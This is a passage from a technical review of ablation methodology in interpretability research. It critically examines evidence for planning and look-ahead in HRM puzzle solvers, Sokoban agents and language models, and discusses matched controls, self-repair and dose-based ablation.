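The most likely cause is a mismatch between the two states. When the slow state is zeroed only once, at the end, a fast state that developed alongside a nearly finished slow state is suddenly paired with a blank one, a combination that never occurred in training. When the slow state is zeroed at every segment, the fast state develops alongside blank slow states, so the two fit together better, and the fast state may even take over some of the storage.

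If this is right, about a quarter of the 26.0 points comes from distribution shift. Missing information is a poor explanation for the extra 6.7 points, because zeroing the slow state in every segment removes what it holds at the end as well as everything it held earlier. The freezing result supports the same conclusion. A network that started normally and updated its slow state for only a segment or two reached about 73%, compared with 55.8% for a network whose slow state was zeroed after 15 segments.

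Two further experiments could settle the question. The first would zero the slow state from segment $k$ to the end, for each $k$. If a mismatch causes the damage, the damage should shrink from 26.0 towards 19.3 points as the run of zeroed segments grows. The second would reset both states to their starting values before the last segment, so that the last segment runs as an ordinary first segment. If this does less damage than zeroing the slow state alone, most of the damage from zeroing the slow state doesn't come from losing the partial solution.

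Dang and Rawlinson describe the original HRM as starting from a random vector rather than zero. If the zeroing at segment 0 came before the first update, it removed no information about the puzzle, and the 6.8 points measure only the effect of an unfamiliar starting point.

### The HRM on mazes

In the maze tests, the measured effect of an ablation depends heavily on the score used. The intact HRM drew a valid path in 93.5% of 200 mazes. When Rodrigues and Kang zeroed the slow state at every segment, the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the share of correct cells fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven cells out of 900. A single missing cell can break a path. Zeroing the fast state at every segment lowered the share of valid paths by 8.5 points and cell accuracy by 0.4 points.

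Zeroing the slow state only at the last segment caused a loss of 38.5 points, again more than zeroing it throughout. The two results differ by only 12 mazes, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Freezing either state had almost no effect on mazes, but this doesn't show that the HRM finds routes without computing them. The share of valid paths was 24.7% after the first segment, 88.7% after the second and about 93% later, so a freeze that begins after the second segment comes too late to interrupt much. To study how the route forms, a researcher would have to intervene on individual updates within the first two segments.

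Zeroing the fast state at any one segment lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points, but replacing it with the fast state from another maze, from segment 4 onward, lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment, where the share fell by 26 points. The network can apparently work briefly without the fast state but not with a wrong one, which again shows the difference between deleted and misleading information.

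Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the fast state holds the path while the network is working on it. That is plausible, but the fast state also holds the maze, since simple readouts could identify every wall from it. A transplant therefore copies the donor's walls along with any route. A path that fits those walls will usually be invalid in the recipient's maze, so a transplant could produce invalid paths even if the fast state holds no route.

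A better donor would be the same maze with a different goal. The walls would then match, and if the fast state holds a route, the network should draw at least part of the path to the donor's goal.

### Schedules the network never trained on

A network may also fail after a change in its steps simply because it learned to work on a fixed schedule. The clearest example is Mimir, a language model with 1.78 billion parameters for English and Danish, which Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mimir*. Its design follows the HRM. In training, it always ran two slow cycles, each with three fast updates followed by one slow update. The researchers then changed these numbers without retraining:

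| Slow cycles | Fast updates per cycle | Total updates | Science questions (multiple choice) | School mathematics | Danish grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 37.3% | 46.6% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 70.8% | 81.1% | 84.6% |
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 8 | 80.0% | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 79.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 80.4% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
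| 3 | 3 | 12 | 74.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Changing the number of fast updates lowered the scores gradually, but changing the number of slow cycles made the model fail, even when the total number of updates stayed the same. With four updates in total, the model scored 46.6% on mathematics with two slow cycles and 0% with one.

This ablation does not show that the slow cycles do the reasoning or planning. With three slow cycles, the model failed to produce a readable answer to 99.3% of the mathematics problems, whereas a model that had lost only its ability to reason would still write a number, usually a wrong one. Grammar correction collapsed just as completely, although it should need much less reasoning. Grammar correction is a rough control task for the selective effect $S$, so there is no sign of a selective loss.

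The training schedule offers a simpler explanation. Mimir always computed its output after two slow cycles, so nothing in training made the slow state usable after one or three. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also conclude that this model is specialized to the number of slow cycles it trained with, and that two cycles may not be necessary in general. The HRM's training, by contrast, scored the answer after every segment. But Mimir also trained with a fixed number of fast updates and still works when that number changes, so a fixed schedule doesn't always make a network fragile.

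Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence that training determines how well a network tolerates extra steps in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*. They trained looped transformers to follow a simple machine through 32 changes of state, with one pass of the loop per change. Models trained only on the final answer were always right after 32 passes, but their accuracy was 60.8% after 33 and 22.3% after 64. The extra pass can't have removed reasoning the answer needed, because the answer was already right. Models with the same design that trained on one randomly chosen position in each sequence still scored 99.8% after 64 passes.

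The same researchers tested freezing on a maze network that Arpit Bansal and colleagues released in 2022. Bansal's group had designed its training to stop extra iterations from spoiling a finished answer. It succeeded in this, since the network solved all 32 test mazes of size 9×9 at every iteration from 25 to 120. Zhou and colleagues ran the intact network first and noted the last iteration at which each cell's answer changed. In a second run, they froze each cell's activations from that iteration onward:

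| When each cell was frozen | 9×9 mazes solved (of 32) | 33×33 mazes solved (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 19 |
| When its answer appeared | 0 | 0 |
| 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| All cells at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

A control experiment stored each cell's answer outside the network when it appeared and let the activations keep changing. The stored answers solved all 32 of the smaller mazes, so every answer was correct when the freeze began. The network evidently needs a cell's activations to keep changing for a few iterations after its answer has settled.

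The looped transformers failed in the same way, and their first error is easy to trace. Freezing each position when its answer appeared left the first two positions correct, but accuracy at the third dropped to 68% in the models trained only on final answers. What the third position received had changed only because the first position had missed one update. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the changing activations may also carry information about timing or order, which later positions use to find their predecessors. A maze network might similarly use recent changes to track where a signal has just arrived.

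The frozen cells might instead have been passing on information that their neighbours still needed to find the route, in which case the freeze did interrupt the reasoning. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. Freezing a cell also doesn't fully fix its answer, because the network computes each answer from a small neighbourhood. The answers drifted in 2.9% of frozen cells, and the scoring is so strict that this is enough to make most mazes count as failures.

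The last row of the table is easier to interpret. Freezing the whole board at iteration 30 did not hurt performance on the small mazes, which the network had already solved, but it prevented the network from solving any of the large ones. Freezing everything at once is a good test of whether a network is still computing, because it avoids the mixture of changing and fixed activations that freezing parts separately creates, which the network has never processed before.

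Researchers can reduce the effect of an unfamiliar step schedule by training the network with a varied number of steps, or by briefly retraining it on the new schedule. When retraining isn't possible, they can compare the drop in performance on look-ahead problems with the drop on matched controls, since an unfamiliar schedule alone should hurt both.

### Settling on an answer without looking ahead

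Even if an intervention really does stop a network from completing its computation, that computation may not be look-ahead. Ren and Liu, in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, offer a rival account of the HRM. They treat a whole segment as a single update $F$ of the hidden state and look for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = F(z^*, x).$$

A fixed point may correspond to the correct solution or to a wrong one. In their account, the HRM settles on the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one closest to its starting state. On some puzzles it reaches the correct one within a few segments. On others it stays near a wrong one, either permanently or for many segments before jumping to the solution. On still others it never settles.

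The HRM's average error falls smoothly from segment to segment, but on a single puzzle the error typically drops quickly at first, stays level for a long time and then falls suddenly to zero. If 16 puzzles each go from wrong to right at a different segment, their average accuracy still rises in 16 even steps. The gradual improvement in Rodrigues and Kang's freezing curve, measured over 1,000 puzzles, therefore doesn't show that the HRM refines each solution gradually.

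Their measurements of individual runs only partly fit the account. On solved puzzles, the slow state converged, with the size of its updates falling from about 3.0 to 0.09. But on failed puzzles it mostly kept oscillating, which looks more like wandering than settling on a wrong answer.

To describe the wrong fixed points, Ren and Liu count the conflicts in the network's current answer $\hat{y}$:

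$$E(\hat{y}) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(\text{count}(d, u) - 1,\ 0),$$

where $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and $\text{count}(d,u)$ is how often digit $d$ occurs in $u$. A row with two 5s adds 1, and a legal grid scores 0. In one puzzle that they examined closely, the wrong fixed point was a shallow minimum of $E$. On the way from there to the solution, the number of conflicts first rose slightly and then fell to zero. They warn that it would be premature to say that the HRM minimizes this quantity.

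Even if it did, that would not be look-ahead, because $E$ measures how good the present grid is and involves no later action or state. It also would not be search in the sense of comparing candidates, because the network holds only one answer at a time. Nothing in these runs shows that the network rejected a wrong fixed point because of where it would lead, although the jump to the right one can look like trying a second candidate.

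Ren and Liu's best evidence that the HRM guesses comes from renaming the digits of a puzzle, which leaves its logic unchanged. A majority vote over nine renamed versions raised the share of puzzles solved from 55.0% to 73.2%, so the outcome depends heavily on arbitrary labels. The HRM also sometimes got a grid with one empty cell wrong, and it kept its correct answers on such easy puzzles only about 75% of the time. These failures are weaker evidence because the HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles, and they disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier ones to its training.

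Like settling, following a fixed chain of consequences is an iterative computation that could be mistaken for look-ahead. Zhou and colleagues' looped transformers follow such a chain. In ten of these models, the researchers replaced the activations at the eighth position with those from a different input. In all 237 test pairs, the remaining 24 states then followed exactly from the inserted one. This is much more convincing than a drop in accuracy, because the researchers predicted the new output in full. It shows that the network computes later states from earlier ones. But the machine's moves are part of the input, so the network has no action to choose.

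In Sokoban or a maze, a transplant could test for look-ahead in a similar way. The experimenter would change only the hidden state's representation of a later part of the route, for instance by making a distant corridor appear blocked, and predict how the next move should change. A network that follows a single stored route might continue regardless or stop at the obstacle. Showing that the network compares alternatives would require a level with two good routes. If it does compare them, making the end of its preferred route look worse should make it take the other route at the first fork, well before the agent reaches the part that changed.

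## Separating lost planning from general damage

Removing enough of any trained network lowers its score, whatever the removed part did. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), for example, reports removing randomly chosen neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. As the share removed approached 10%, its scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming all fell to zero. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the drop in the mathematics score doesn't show that they were specifically responsible for mathematics.

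The damage spreads because each layer learned to work with the complete output of earlier layers. If some of that output is missing, the layer's own output goes wrong, and later layers receive both the error and the original gap. In a game, errors also build up over many moves. Suppose an ablation makes a Sokoban network play a push that makes the level unsolvable on a random 1% of its moves. The network will then fail about 26% of the 30-move levels it used to solve and 45% of the 60-move levels. Levels that need look-ahead may well have longer solutions, so these random errors could look like a selective loss of look-ahead. The control levels should therefore match the look-ahead levels in solution length as well as difficulty.

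To estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from general damage, a researcher can run a matched control, which is an ablation of equal size on a part of the network that nobody thinks is involved in planning. "Equal size" is hard to define, however.

### What a control has to match

Most studies match the number of units ablated, for instance by comparing five suspected attention heads with five random ones. The number of units is a poor measure of an ablation's size when a few units matter far more than the rest. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disrupting a small set of neurons made a model with over 1.1 billion neurons collapse completely, and that performance fell suddenly as the disruption grew. A random set of the same size would almost certainly miss these neurons. The comparison would then make them seem specific to the task being studied, although the model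 needs them for everything.

A control can also reverse the apparent result. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed 18 layers of one type from a small Qwen model, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose to 268,337. Removing 18 random layers raised perplexity even more, to 1.7 million on average, so the first result doesn't show that layers of that type are especially important.

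The layer matters too, because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. Huang matched controls on both the number of heads and their layers. Huang first found the five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal most hurt a copying task, in which the model has to continue a repeated list of words. Huang then measured the effects of removing those heads on new examples. Removing one of them lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets of five from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of each kind had as large an average effect as the chosen five. Huang removed the heads one at a time, so these results don't show the effect of removing all five together.

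Huang also checked a second task, arithmetic, and found much weaker evidence that the heads specialize in copying. The five heads affected copying more than arithmetic, with a difference of 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a bigger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads clearly matter more than most others, but they may matter for nearly everything GPT-2 does.

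The mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* pass both tests. Removing them lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, compared with 6.0 points for five random heads, and lowered scores on general tasks by only 1.0 point. But it also lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, so the heads may only handle numbers, and it would be premature to call them reasoning heads.

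In a planning experiment, the researcher can combine the two tests by calculating the selective effect $S$ for both the suspected part and the control part. Suppose removing the suspected part lowers performance by 30 points on look-ahead levels and 10 on control levels, while removing the control part lowers it by 12 and 8. The selective effects are 20 and 4 points, so about 16 points of the loss are specific to both the suspected part and the look-ahead levels.

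A control ablation should also change the network's activations as much as the ablation being tested, since removing a barely active part changes very little. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) uses such a control for image classifiers. Replacing a block's output $x$ with its average $\bar{x}$ changes the output by $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. The control instead adds $\Pi\Delta$ to $x$, where $\Pi$ shuffles the channels. This change has the same size and is made at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

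In DeiT-Small, an ordinary transformer, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did. In the smallest MambaVision network, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the two did almost the same damage, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 points. This is partly because removing any one block there lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average. But the blocks differed in sensitivity. For a change of the same size, the network lost several times as much accuracy at attention blocks as at the others. A ranking of blocks by ablation damage could therefore mostly reflect which places in the network are fragile.

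### The path channels in Sokoban

In their Sokoban experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues matched the number of units they ablated. They call the 59 channels that seem to hold the plan "path channels". Of these, 20 mark where boxes will move, 10 mark where the agent will move, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels include object channels, next-action channels, and 21 that the researchers could not interpret.

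At every step of the game, the ablation wiped a channel's memory and recomputed the channel from a single observation. The channel could still respond to the board and to the intact channels, but it could not keep a route from one step to the next.

| Channels wiped | Loss of solve rate | Approximate solve rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.6% |
| 37 non-path channels | 10.5% | 69% |
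| 37 random path channels | 41.3% | 45% |
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% | 32% |

The losses appear to be percentages of the original solve rate, since the same study describes an ablation that left no levels solved as a 100% drop. The last column is calculated on that assumption from the intact network's solve rate on medium levels. In percentage points, the three losses would be about 8, 32 and 44.

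Comparing the losses of 57.6% and 10.5% is unfair because the first came from ablating 59 channels and the second from ablating 37. With 37 channels ablated in each set, the losses are 41.3% and 10.5%, so ablating the path channels still does about four times as much damage. The difference of 30.8 percentage points is about ten times the combined margin of error.

Wiping the remaining 22 path channels raises the loss by only 16.3 percentage points. If wiping each path channel removes the same share of the levels still being solved, the loss from wiping 37 channels predicts a loss of 57.2% from wiping all 59, almost exactly the measured figure. The data therefore give no sign that the first 37 channels differ from the rest, as one would expect if they were chosen at random.

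The control set is also reasonably well matched to the path channels by layer, although the researchers do not describe this as part of the design. The appendix lists 19, 20 and 20 path channels in the three layers, and 13, 12 and 12 other channels. A random set of 37 path channels would contain about 12 from each layer, much like the control set.

The study doesn't report how much each ablation changed the activations. Its appendix describes the 21 uninterpreted channels, more than half of the control set, as "not very useful". If these channels are mostly inactive or weakly connected to the rest of the network, ablating them would do little damage even if the path channels had nothing to do with planning.

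Kousar and Zia's shuffled control would need adapting here, because shuffling the changes among the path channels could write false moves or false obstacles into the plan, which might do more harm than deleting it. It would be better to make changes of the same size in the non-path channels, or at least to compare the average size of the change in the two sets.

The two sets also differ in how much they depend on memory. A channel that marks the targets can recover its contents from the board, and a channel that holds the next action can recover them from the path channels. Wiping the memory of these channels should therefore reduce performance only slightly, even if the network could not play without the channels themselves. An informal note in the appendix records that ablating one of the object channels on its own changed the outcome on 18 of 20 levels, so that channel seems to be very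 important. The 10.5% loss shows only that the network can do without the *memory* in these channels, not the channels themselves.

This makes the experiment good evidence that the network needs the information its path channels carry from step to step, but weaker evidence that it needs a plan, since the ablation could disrupt some other long-running computation in the same way. A better control set would be channels that also carry information over many steps, but about something other than future moves. Such channels may be difficult to find in this network.

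The control set may not even be free of plan information. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from features of the present board, and then from the board and the agent's future moves together:

| Channels | Correlation using the board | Correlation using the board and future moves |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20.8% | 66.4% |
| Agent movement | 13.3% | 50.8% |
| Combined directions | 23.4% | 48.0% |
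| Objects | 70.7% | 76.7% |
| Uninterpreted | 15.5% | 40.2% |

Future moves improve the prediction of the uninterpreted channels by about 25 percentage points, the same as for the channels that combine directions. Some of this improvement may come from the next action, which the researchers included among the future moves. Still, channels that the network barely needs seem to contain information about the future. Only the box-movement channels clearly differ from the uninterpreted ones in this analysis.

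The most important missing control is a set of levels that need no look-ahead. The ablation results come only from medium levels, and the researchers did not separate those that need look-ahead from those that don't. Easy levels would be a poor control because the intact network solves 99.3% of them, compared with 76.6% of medium levels. To calculate $S$, the researchers would need two equally hard groups of medium levels, one with traps and one without.

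They also ran the channel ablation on only one network. They found similar path channels, with similar connections between them, in four others, but did not report whether wiping those channels had the same effect. The control for the number of channels seems to use a single random subset, and repeating it with many subsets would show how much the 41.3% depends on which channels were chosen.

### Rewriting a plan as well as removing it

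General damage can easily make an agent fail, but it is unlikely to make the agent play a particular move that the researcher chose in advance. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also edited the channels' activations over 10,000 steps of play, based on the meaning they had assigned to each channel, and checked whether the agent took the new action they intended.

| What they edited | Success rate |
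|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Directions found by an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The probes are the linear readouts from earlier Sokoban studies. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

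A damaged agent that moved at random would make any given move only a quarter of the time. The scoring may have been more lenient, because the description allows a step to count if any of the three alternative actions worked. Random moves would then succeed on 58% of steps. Only the box-movement result is well above 58%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower agent-movement score to steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels have no effect.

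The highest score, from editing the next-action channels, is the weakest evidence of planning. These channels lie just before the output, and a network that relied entirely on heuristics would also have to represent its chosen action somewhere. Editing the movement channels is more informative because they represent moves over a longer period. But this test also checks only the next action, so it can't show that changing a later part of the route would affect what the agent does now.

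If removing a part lowers performance, the network normally needs that part, but the drop doesn't show what for. Successfully editing the part shows that it *can* control the agent, though it might normally be inactive. The movement channels pass both tests, which makes it hard to explain the drop as general damage alone.

The network puts negative activations at walls, and these appear to spread backwards along a blocked route and erase it. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the route survived in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold near ones. The survival of a blocked route is a more specific prediction than a lower solve rate, and the result supports the idea that the network revises a route because of an obstacle further along.

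In another test, researchers cut the connections between the "push down" and "push right" channels on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppresses the other within a few steps, but after the cut both remained active. The ablation changed the plan itself, as predicted.

In another test, the network started with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. It took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it took the shorter one. So the network does choose between routes, but apparently by which connects first and most strongly, not by total length. The test used a single constructed level, and the result would be more convincing if it held across many.

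### When random features do as much damage

Rodrigues and Kang ran a similar kind of control on the HRM, the small recurrent puzzle solver, with a very different result. They first used linear probes to read facts about a puzzle from its hidden state. At the last segment, the probes could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell's digit conflicted with another in its row. Each probe defines a direction $\hat{w}$ in the 512-dimensional state $z$ of a cell, and the researchers removed it with

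$$z \leftarrow z - (z^\top \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

This ablation deletes the part of the state along $\hat{w}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. It had small effects on Sudoku and mazes, about the same as removing random directions. The probes had found information in the state, but there was no sign that the HRM used these particular directions. The HRM might still use the same information elsewhere in the state. Probes trained with different random seeds found somewhat different directions for the same fact, so removing one may leave much of the information behind.

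Rodrigues and Kang then trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of many learned features, with only a few active at a time. They converted the HRM's state into 2,048 such features, set some of them to zero, converted the result back and let the HRM continue. They compared the 50 features with the largest activations with 50 random ones:

| Network and task | Top 50 features | 50 random features |
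|---|---|---|
| Released HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Released HRM, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| Fine-tuned HRM, ARC puzzles | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| HRM retrained in the usual way, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| HRM retrained with fuller training, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of valid paths for mazes and in cell accuracy for the other tasks. None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. The HRM normally learns only from the last update in each segment, but in the fuller training it learned from all of them. Removing features then did far more damage, but removing the top features still did no more damage than removing random ones.

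Without the control, the 29.64-point drop would look like strong evidence that these features do something important for solving Sudoku. Bayes' rule shows why it is not. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the top features have a special function, and $D$ the observed drop. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(\text{not } H \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

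The drop in performance is evidence for the planning hypothesis $H$ only if it is more likely when $H$ is true than when $H$ is false. If ablating 50 random features produces the same drop, the likelihood ratio is close to one, however large the drop is. A 5-point drop would be much better evidence if ablating random features caused no drop.

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the HRM's computation is spread across its state. At least some of the damage has a simpler explanation. In the autoencoder they examined, 1,799 of the 2,048 features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. A random set of 50 would contain about 44 of these, and zeroing a feature that is already zero changes nothing. It would be strange for zeroing such a set to do as much damage as zeroing the 50 most active features.

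Both ablations, however, also replaced the HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. If the copying caused most of the damage, the choice of features would hardly matter. This would also help explain an odd result in the appendix, where removing 32 features lowered performance by about 12 points but removing 50 or 64 lowered it by only about 4. The drops for the top and random sets changed together, which suggests that something common to both ablations caused the damage.

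Rodrigues and Kang do not report an obvious control, which is to pass the state through the autoencoder without removing any features. They measured every drop against the untouched HRM. If the autoencoder's copy of the state alone causes a drop of nearly 30 points in the more fully trained network, the last row of the table is almost no evidence of how the HRM solves puzzles.

Removing the 16 most active features lowered the Sudoku score by 3.08 points, compared with 2.13 for a random 16. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it didn't persist with larger sets. Ranking features by activity may be a bad way to find important ones, since a feature could be very active on every puzzle without affecting the answer.

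### Parts that every task needs

Removing a part can do far more damage than removing its matched control, even if the part has no special connection to the task. Li and Subramani tested this on circuits, which are sets of parts that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task, they scored every part of a language model on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts.

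They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each part without patching it. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they removed a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. "Necessity" in the table below is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the control, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's.

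| Parts in the circuit | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Individual neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 points |

The first row shows that random controls may not be enough to rule out general damage. Removing these circuits did far more damage than removing the controls, but removing the addition circuit, for example, could hurt an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The circuits shared many parts, mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks.

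The control for these circuits was probably also flawed. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so the control could not include any. Some of the 56% may therefore reflect the difference between losing MLP blocks and losing attention heads. The Sokoban study had a milder version of this problem, because only 37 channels remained after the researchers set aside the 59 they suspected. When the suspected part makes up most of a network, a fair control has to use smaller subsets of both the suspected part and the rest.

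Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, as were circuits made of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, where the gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy. In the autoencoder experiment, Li and Subramani avoided the problem with the HRM ablations by adding the autoencoder's copying error back into the activations, so the model behaved normally until they removed a feature.

A researcher studying Sokoban could find the channels that matter most on levels with traps, and an equal number that matter most on equally hard levels without traps. The researcher would then remove each set separately and test the network on both groups of levels. Channels that the network needs for everything would appear in both sets. This is a harder test than removing random channels, because the control set also contains channels that the network needs.

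The neuron circuits had their own weakness, in that few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. On average, the task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on any one prompt. The features behaved similarly on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. Removing the 256 features that most prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A network could likewise store its plans in different units on different levels, and removing only the units common to all levels would then miss them.

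## When removing a part changes little

An ablation can fail to detect a plan even when it removes the part that the network uses to make it, because another part may do the same job, just as two brain areas can each trigger rapid eye movements. A null result, in which performance stays about the same, therefore doesn't show that the network wasn't using the removed part.

Suppose that either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply the same fact about a future move:

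| Heads in place | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| A only | 90% |
| Neither | 50% |

Removing head A or head B alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. The selective effect $S$ would also be zero for each of them, however well the researcher had matched the problems.

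The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the 40 points. It averages what each head adds over every order in which a researcher could restore the heads. If A goes back first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 90% and B then adds nothing. If B goes back first, the reverse happens. Each head adds 40 points in one order and none in the other, so each gets 20.

Two different mechanisms could produce this table. In one, both heads always contribute. Each might add 3 to the log odds of the right move, while on 40% of problems the rest of the network subtracts 1. On those problems the log odds are +5 with both heads, +2 with one and −1 with neither. Removing one head doesn't change accuracy but lowers the log odds by 3, so measuring the log odds would reveal its contribution. In the other, B contributes only when A is missing, and removing either head alone doesn't change even the log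 odds.

### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first described the second arrangement, in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out which of two people receives an object. The paper traced the answer to three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the log odds of the right name over the wrong one fell by only 5%. They called the eight heads that had the most direct influence on the output after the removal "backup name movers". They suspected that dropout was the cause, since it favors networks that have spares.

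Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it. They removed one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When they removed a middle layer, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

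Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They compared two quantities. One is the change in the right token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability. The other is the change in the head's direct effect, $DE$, which is what its output adds to that logit without passing through any later part. Then

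$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE.$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this compensation, called self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. On average it only partly offset the loss of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded that effect. They doubted that a single mechanism would explain it.

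Some of it doesn't involve another part taking over at all. Before computing the logits, these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, $\sigma$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $\sigma'$ is the new size and no other part changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta DE.$$

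If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss from removing the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. A researcher can prevent the rescaling by holding the divisor at its intact value during the ablation.

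### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is mostly the release of an opposition that was already there. They gave four language models pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

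Let $a$ be the core's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to $m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the partner's activation. Any other replacement value $v$ also has a dose,

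$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The head in the earlier worked example, whose output was always 4 or 6, shows how much the usual methods differ on this scale:

| Replacement | Dose when the output was 6 | Dose when the output was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | −5 | +5 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

Zero ablation makes this head send a signal five times the natural strength instead of no signal. The signal is wrong on half the problems and right on the other half. Resampling leaves the head unchanged on about half the draws, so a small average drop may partly reflect draws that removed nothing. Mean ablation works perfectly here, but real activations are less regular. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of GPT-2's name movers with its mean, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

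They then measured how much each later part $r$ contributes to the correct verdict while the core is held at a given dose. The contribution, $E_r$, is how far the verdict's margin falls when they replace $r$'s activation with its value on the partner statement. Between doses of −1 and 1, it followed something close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a positive $\gamma_r$ a relay and one with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight.

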